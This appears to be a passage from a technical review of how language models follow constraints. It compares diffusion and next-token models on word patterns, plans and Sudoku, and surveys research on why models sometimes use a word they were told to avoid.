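GPT-2's failures on word patterns show a weakness of writing from left to right. If "cat" is an unlikely second word after the first one GPT-2 chose, the rule still allows GPT-2 to add letters to the first word, and it may do so until it runs out of space. Guidance ensures that a valid ending remains possible, but the model may not reach it.

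We can learn little from these results about how the models represent constraints, because the program largely ensures that the output satisfies them. LLaDA satisfied nearly all the word patterns while producing almost unreadable text, so its success came from DINGO and not from any grasp of the rule. A model that had learned nothing could produce valid JSON if a program removed every invalid choice. A schema can require a field called "refund_approved" to be true or false, but the model still has to apply the refund rule to choose the right value.

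### Supplying a plan

If diffusion models have trouble making distant parts of an answer agree, giving them an outline should help. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, then added the plan to the prompts of both LLaDA and the next-token model LLaMA 3.1 8B.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA | LLaMA with plan |
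|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

On GSM8K, the plan helped LLaDA twice as much as it helped LLaMA, and on HumanEval about ten times as much. St Sauver's explanation is that a next-token model builds its answer from what it has already written, while a diffusion model has to coordinate many positions before any of them contains text. A plan gives all the positions shared context from the first step.

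The plan helped LLaDA more than LLaMA on GSM8K, probably not only because LLaMA had less room to improve. St Sauver also tested a compressed version of LLaMA that scored 73.2% without a plan. The plan eliminated 26.5% of its errors, compared with 47.5% of LLaDA's. On the other two tests, the plan helped LLaDA and LLaMA about equally, so the extra benefit for diffusion depends on the task.

Errors from filling in several tokens at once seem to explain only part of that benefit. The basic version of LLaDA filled in 256 tokens in 128 steps, or two per step. (Another part of the paper gives 64 steps, which would be four per step.) With 256 steps, or one token per step, its GSM8K score rose from 75.6% to 79.3%, about a third as much as it rose with the plan.

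LLaDA also followed bad plans. A plan with the wrong method reduced its score to 59.3%. With a plan that had the right method but altered numbers, it scored 74.5%, slightly below its score with no plan. St Sauver takes this to mean that the model follows a plan's strategy but not its numbers. But the unaltered plans gave 86.9% in the same experiment, so altering the numbers removed the entire benefit, and they evidently matter too.

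At the first step, LLaDA's blank positions gave the plan 1.8 times as much attention as its length would predict. They also gave extra attention to random tokens that replaced the plan, so high attention to text doesn't show that the model uses it well.

### Sudoku

Plans did not help LLaDA with Sudoku, which is hard because every number constrains others in all directions. Writing in any order should be most useful here, because a model can start with the squares it is sure about. Bertolani and colleagues tested several models on a Sudoku task from *Beyond Autoregression*, a 2025 paper by Ye and colleagues on diffusion models for planning. Dream solved 75% of the puzzles and LLaDA 46%, while Qwen3-8B solved 8%.

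The advantage seems to come mostly from filling in the whole grid at once, not from diffusion pretraining. Dream beat LLaDA even though Dream started as a next-token model. Fast-dLLM also started as a next-token model, but it writes in blocks and solved only 1%. The models also differ in their training data, which could account for some of these results.

The scores also depend heavily on the setup. Bertolani and colleagues report each model's best result across several settings. St Sauver tested LLaDA on four-by-four grids and got no more than 11.6%.

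### What writing in any order can add

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Powerful Ways to Generate* that writing in any order does not by itself let a model solve more problems. If a masked diffusion model fills in one token per step, a similar model that writes from left to right can reproduce its process by writing the position and content of each choice, such as "square 12 is 7, square 3 is 1". The left-to-right model needs only a fixed number of extra layers and an output longer by at most a constant factor.

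The theorem covers what a network could compute with suitable parameters, not what it will learn. Unlike an ordinary next-token model, the left-to-right model in the proof reads in both directions and has mask symbols to work with. A diffusion model may still find a good order more easily in practice. Yang and colleagues cite results for models trained specifically on Sudoku, in which a next-token model solved 87.18% of the puzzles and an any-order diffusion model solved 89.49%. The next-token result probably depends on training solutions that list the squares in a helpful order.

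Filling several tokens per step is faster in theory. Yang and colleagues prove that a masked diffusion model can carry out a parallel algorithm in about as many steps as the algorithm takes. For example, it can check whether a network of $n$ points is connected in a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, while a next-token model needs a number proportional to $n$. This is consistent with the refund example, because separately chosen words can clash only when several answers are possible, and in these algorithms the text so far fully determines each new token.

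Like next-token models, ordinary masked diffusion models cannot take back a token. If a diffusion model has filled in both "approved" and "withhold", both words stay. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a model that can also turn tokens back into masks and insert or delete positions. It solved 99.28% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on 100 examples, while the other two models had five times as many parameters and had trained on 1.8 million examples. For constraints that link distant parts of an answer, being able to correct choices may matter more than being able to make them in any order.

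## Why do models break prohibitions they have registered?

Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant to write to a customer without using the word "refund". To obey, the model has to represent the word, represent that it is forbidden, and make it unlikely wherever it would otherwise fit. If only the last step fails, the model has registered the prohibition but still breaks it.

The first step is almost guaranteed, because the instruction names the word. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes to detect 17 kinds of topic, such as weapons and privacy, in Llama-3.1-8B. They looked only at cases where the model obeyed an instruction to avoid the topic. With hidden states averaged over all tokens, the mean probe score in an early layer was 0.79 for prompts that forbade the topic, 0.76 for prompts that requested it and 0.16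 for prompts that didn't mention it.

The texts that followed the prohibition were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden topic than texts written without any instruction about it. For example, when told not to write about self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management. A trace of a forbidden word in the hidden states is therefore not evidence that the model is about to use it, and the model may even need that trace to avoid the word.

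### Semantic pressure

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied the last step using 2,500 short prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". The prompts told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with exactly one English word. A second version of each prompt also told it not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each of these prompts and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

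Semantic pressure, written $P_0$, is the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. The same word can appear with different capitals and with or without a space in front, so the definition adds up these spellings $v$:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{the word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The second factor prevents "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". Rana then fitted a curve to all 40,000 answers:

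$$\text{violation rate} = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.674, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. The rate is 17% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.9. The table compares the rate the curve gives at the middle of each range with the rate Rana measured.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Measured violations |
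|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 38.6% | 43.9% |

Rana's measured rates at the two ends are more extreme than the curve's values at 0.1 and 0.9, probably because most prompts in those ranges have a pressure close to 0 or 1. The curve gives 5% at a pressure of 0 and 45% at a pressure of 1, close to the measured rates.

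The prohibition clearly has some effect. In the highest pressure range, the model would give the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without the prohibition, but it did so 44% of the time with it. Pressure predicts average violation rates much better than it predicts the results of single prompts. Many high-pressure prompts produced no violations, and the curve explains only a small part of the variation between individual answers.

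Some of these violations may also come from a conflict between instructions. If a model is told to name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris", it has no correct answer left. A model that says "Paris" anyway may be putting accuracy ahead of the prohibition. An assistant writing an email can usually find another wording, so the 44% probably overstates how often it would break a prohibition.

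### Weak suppression in the last layers

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top-choice answer contained the forbidden word, and as a success otherwise. The table compares the two groups at high pressure, where most of the failures occurred. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

| Prompts with pressure of at least 0.8 | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 465 | 438 |
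| Drop in the word's probability under the prohibition | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| First token's probability without the prohibition | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| First token's probability with the prohibition | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Layer 27 MLP's effect on the first token's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Layer 27 attention's effect on the first token's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |

(The first token can also begin a different word, so its probability falls less than that of the whole word.)

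Part of the gap in the second row follows from the definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely. The next two rows are more informative. Without the prohibition, the word was almost equally likely in both groups, so the failures were not simply due to the model favouring the word more strongly. With the prohibition, the logit lens showed the groups separating in layers 22 to 27. The word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell in the successes, but kept rising in the failures.

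The MLPs in these layers pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, but in the failures they pushed harder and attention pushed against it less. This differs from the late shortcuts Zhou and colleagues found under negation, where blocking late attention made answers more accurate.

The amount of attention to the forbidden word doesn't explain the failures. The last token attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

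Rana also ran an activation patching experiment on 250 prompts, replacing the last token's hidden state under the prohibition with the state from the same prompt without the prohibition, one layer at a time. Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In the successes, replacing it after layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38, but this was bound to happen because the final state alone determines the prediction.

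Replacing the state at layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, even though the new state contained no information about the prohibition. Layers 26 and 27 must have restored most of the suppression by attending to the instruction again. So when the model obeys, much of the suppression seems to happen in the last two layers.

In the failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. Rana takes this to mean that the prohibition had made the word more likely. That is true of some failures, but the patching sample drew equally from all five pressure ranges where it could, so it heavily overrepresented low-pressure failures. In the high-pressure failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average.

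All of this evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Larger or newer models may suppress words more reliably, or do so in other layers.

### Naming the forbidden word

A prohibition can backfire because it puts the forbidden word into the prompt. In Rana's experiment, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. It lowered the probability noticeably but not enough in another 40% of failures, and by no more than 0.1 in the remaining third.

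When the model failed at low pressure, the prohibition had typically backfired, and the word's probability rose by 0.41 on average. Only 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts failed. In the others, the probability fell by just 0.02 because it was already low. Averaged over all 1,004 prompts, the prohibition did not make the word less likely. If a model is unlikely to use a word, it may be safer not to mention it.

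Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar effect in most of the nine open next-token models they tested. Their prompts introduce a topic, forbid a word and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was usually more likely soon after the prohibition than after the longest continuations. But any word is more likely to recur soon after it appears, so this comparison doesn't show that forbidding the word made it more likely.

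A control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would settle this, but neither experiment included one. If "The word 'Paris' has five letters" made "Paris" as likely as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" does, the mention would be responsible, and "do not" would have failed to counteract it.

### Signs of obedience before the answer

Violations are easy to predict when the answer is one word, because the last prompt token's final hidden state determines how likely the forbidden word is. Longer answers are a better test of whether a model's hidden states show in advance whether it will obey.

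In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict whether the answer would follow an instruction. The probes' AUC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction (guessing gives 0.5), but between 0.41 and 0.56 on kinds of instruction missing from their training data, including forbidden keywords. The probes had apparently learned signals specific to particular kinds of instruction rather than a general signal of whether the model would comply.

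Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes that abstain when their confidence is low. One probe used the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request. It made a prediction for 83% of the requests in a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. Predicting whether the model would produce the required JSON format was much harder, and on one of three datasets the probe abstained every time.

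Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their wording, so a probe might predict refusals from the topic alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, checks for this kind of problem. Its best probe scored 0.97 at the last token of the prompt, 17 points more than the prompts' surface features could explain.

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict this evidence, but its design guaranteed that probes would fail before the answer began. Probes were near chance until that point and then rose to between 85% and 95%, from which Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints while writing instead of planning ahead. To get examples of failure, they paired each prompt with an answer that was correct for a different prompt, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words, so each prompt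 appeared with both good and bad answers. Under a causal mask, the prompt's hidden states are the same in both cases, so no probe could tell them apart.

A model may not apply a constraint even when a probe detects it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied constraints that a prompt implies but does not state. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car. Probes detected whether such a constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

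Li and colleagues then copied in the last token's hidden state from a version of the prompt that stated the constraint outright. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the log-odds towards the right answer by 6.4, multiplying the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint but that this information doesn't reach the decision. Yet the model's accuracy was 25 points higher when the prompt stated the constraint than when it included a neutral sentence of the same length. The constraint can evidently affect the answer, but by a route that doesn't depend on the hidden state they copied.

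Conversely, a model can obey a prohibition it can't report. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five ingredients, such as garlic and butter, and never stated the rule in the prompt. One version learned from corrected recipes and another from a reward for leaving the ingredients out. Both avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients they would avoid, they named fewer of the five than the original model did.

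The version trained by reward also mentioned the ingredients less often when asked what a professional chef would use, naming at least one for 14% of dishes, down from 93%. It seems to have learned to make five words unlikely everywhere, rather than to follow a rule about its own recipes. High compliance therefore doesn't prove that a model represents a prohibition, just as a successful probe doesn't prove that the model will obey it.

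### Prompting, blocking and editing

If suppression is too weak, a developer can strengthen it at several points. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these options using 194 Italian cards for Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it or any of the closely related words on a list. The table shows how often the description followed every rule.

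| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34.0% | 24.7% | – |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Words blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words blocked as they appear | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Hidden states edited | 55.7% | – | – |

The words on a Taboo card are high-pressure by design, but models obeyed the prohibition far more often in the Taboo test than in Rana's high-pressure prompts. The two tests used different models, and a description leaves room for other words in a way that a one-word answer doesn't. Reasoning before the answer helped GPT-OSS-20B considerably, perhaps because the model could check its wording against the list of forbidden words.

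Like the tools that enforce a format, blocking works outside the network. In nearly all the remaining errors, the model said the target word, which the program didn't block and the prompt didn't forbid. Blocking in advance can also ban far too many tokens. One card listed the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are common Italian words, the program banned 2,171 tokens. The second method avoids this by waiting until the model completes a forbidden word, then going back and making it choose again.

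Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for each forbidden word, then pushed the hidden states in one late layer away from those features. This edit worked much less well than a prompt listing the forbidden words, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the edited model never received that list. Using the prompt and the edit together would show whether the edit improves on the prompt alone.

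Obeying the rules doesn't ensure a useful description. Human players guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking, 31% of those from the edited model and 23% of those written with prompting alone. Only eight people took part, so these differences are uncertain, but prompting may make the models overcautious and vague.

Another option is to increase attention to the instruction. Nie, Li and colleagues did this in diffusion models by adding a fixed amount to the attention scores. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, add only as much as seems necessary. If the instruction currently receives a share $\psi_{\text{current}}$ of a token's attention and the target share is $\psi_{\text{target}}$, their program adds

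$$\log \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_{\text{current}}}$$

to the scores of the instruction's tokens, and nothing if the share is already large enough. With a target of 10% and a current share of 2%, this multiplies the instruction's weight by five and raises its share to 9.3%. A very high target made the output incoherent.

Seven next-token models followed every instruction in an average of 50.7% of IFEval prompts, up from 43.0%. (This is a relative gain of about 18%, calculated from the paper's results table, but its text gives 26%.) The models also refused harmful requests more often, with little change on harmless ones. But on a separate test, compliance with constraints on wording, the type closest to a ban on a word, improved only slightly.

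That fits Rana's finding that attention to the instruction barely differed between successes and failures. Venkateswaran and Contractor's method also preserves the relative attention among words in the instruction, so it strengthens "Paris" as much as "Do not". Testing a version that raised attention only to "Do not" would show whether strengthening "Paris" limits the method's effect on forbidden words.

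### What the objective contributes

Semantic pressure should appear under every pretraining objective that this report compares, because they all use the same loss for each predicted token. Suppose a word fills a particular gap in a share $q$ of the training examples with the same visible text, and the model gives it probability $p$. The average loss, counting all other words together, is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

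The expected training loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match those in the training text, whether the missing text is at the end of the visible text or in the middle. If "Paris" nearly always completes "The capital of France is" in the training text, next-token, masked, diffusion and encoder-decoder models should all learn to give it a high probability.

Pretraining teaches a model how often a banned word appears after the ban, not how often it should. Words tend to recur within a text, and explicit bans on a word are probably rare, so any of these objectives could teach a model to make a word more likely after it is banned. Instruction tuning would then have to teach the model to make the word less likely.

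The objectives could still differ in how well the model learns to suppress the prohibited word. In diffusion pretraining, only half the training weight on predicting a later word comes from cases where an earlier "not" is visible, which might weaken the influence of "not". The order in which the model writes words could also matter. A diffusion model that fills in its most confident predictions first would place a word early if the context strongly favored it and the prohibition hadn't made it unlikely enough, and most such models can't change a word once they've placed it.

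No published study appears to have measured this in a diffusion model. The nearest work enforces constraints from outside the model. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), for example, restricts the model's choices at each step. Its results, like DINGO's, can't show whether the model would have obeyed the rule unaided.

Rana's prompts would make a suitable test. Researchers could give each model three versions of every prompt: one that doesn't mention the word, one that mentions it without forbidding it, and one that forbids it. The answers should be a single token in every model. A diffusion model would receive one mask symbol followed by the end of the answer, which fixes the answer's length at one token. For a fair comparison, the other models' probabilities should be rescaled to cover only one-token answers.

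The drop in probability is a poor measure of suppression, because a word that starts at 10% can't fall by more than 10 points. With $P_1$ as the word's probability under the prohibition, the change in log-odds avoids this problem:

$$S = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - \log\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}$$

By this measure, a fall from 90% to 50% is as large as one from 10% to 1.2%. Researchers could then compare $S$ between models at equal $P_0$. They could also separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning the word by replacing $P_0$ with the probability from the version that only mentions it.

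The diffusion comparison could use the matched pair of models that Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch. For encoder-decoder models, Zhang and colleagues' instruction-tuned pairs are similarly matched at five sizes, and their single-stack models with a two-way prompt would help separate the effect of the attention mask. If $S$ were about the same in every model at equal $P_0$, the weakness would probably come from the text and the instruction tuning. A consistently larger $S$ in the diffusion model than in its next-token partner would be the first evidence that its training or how it processes the prompt helps it obey a prohibition.
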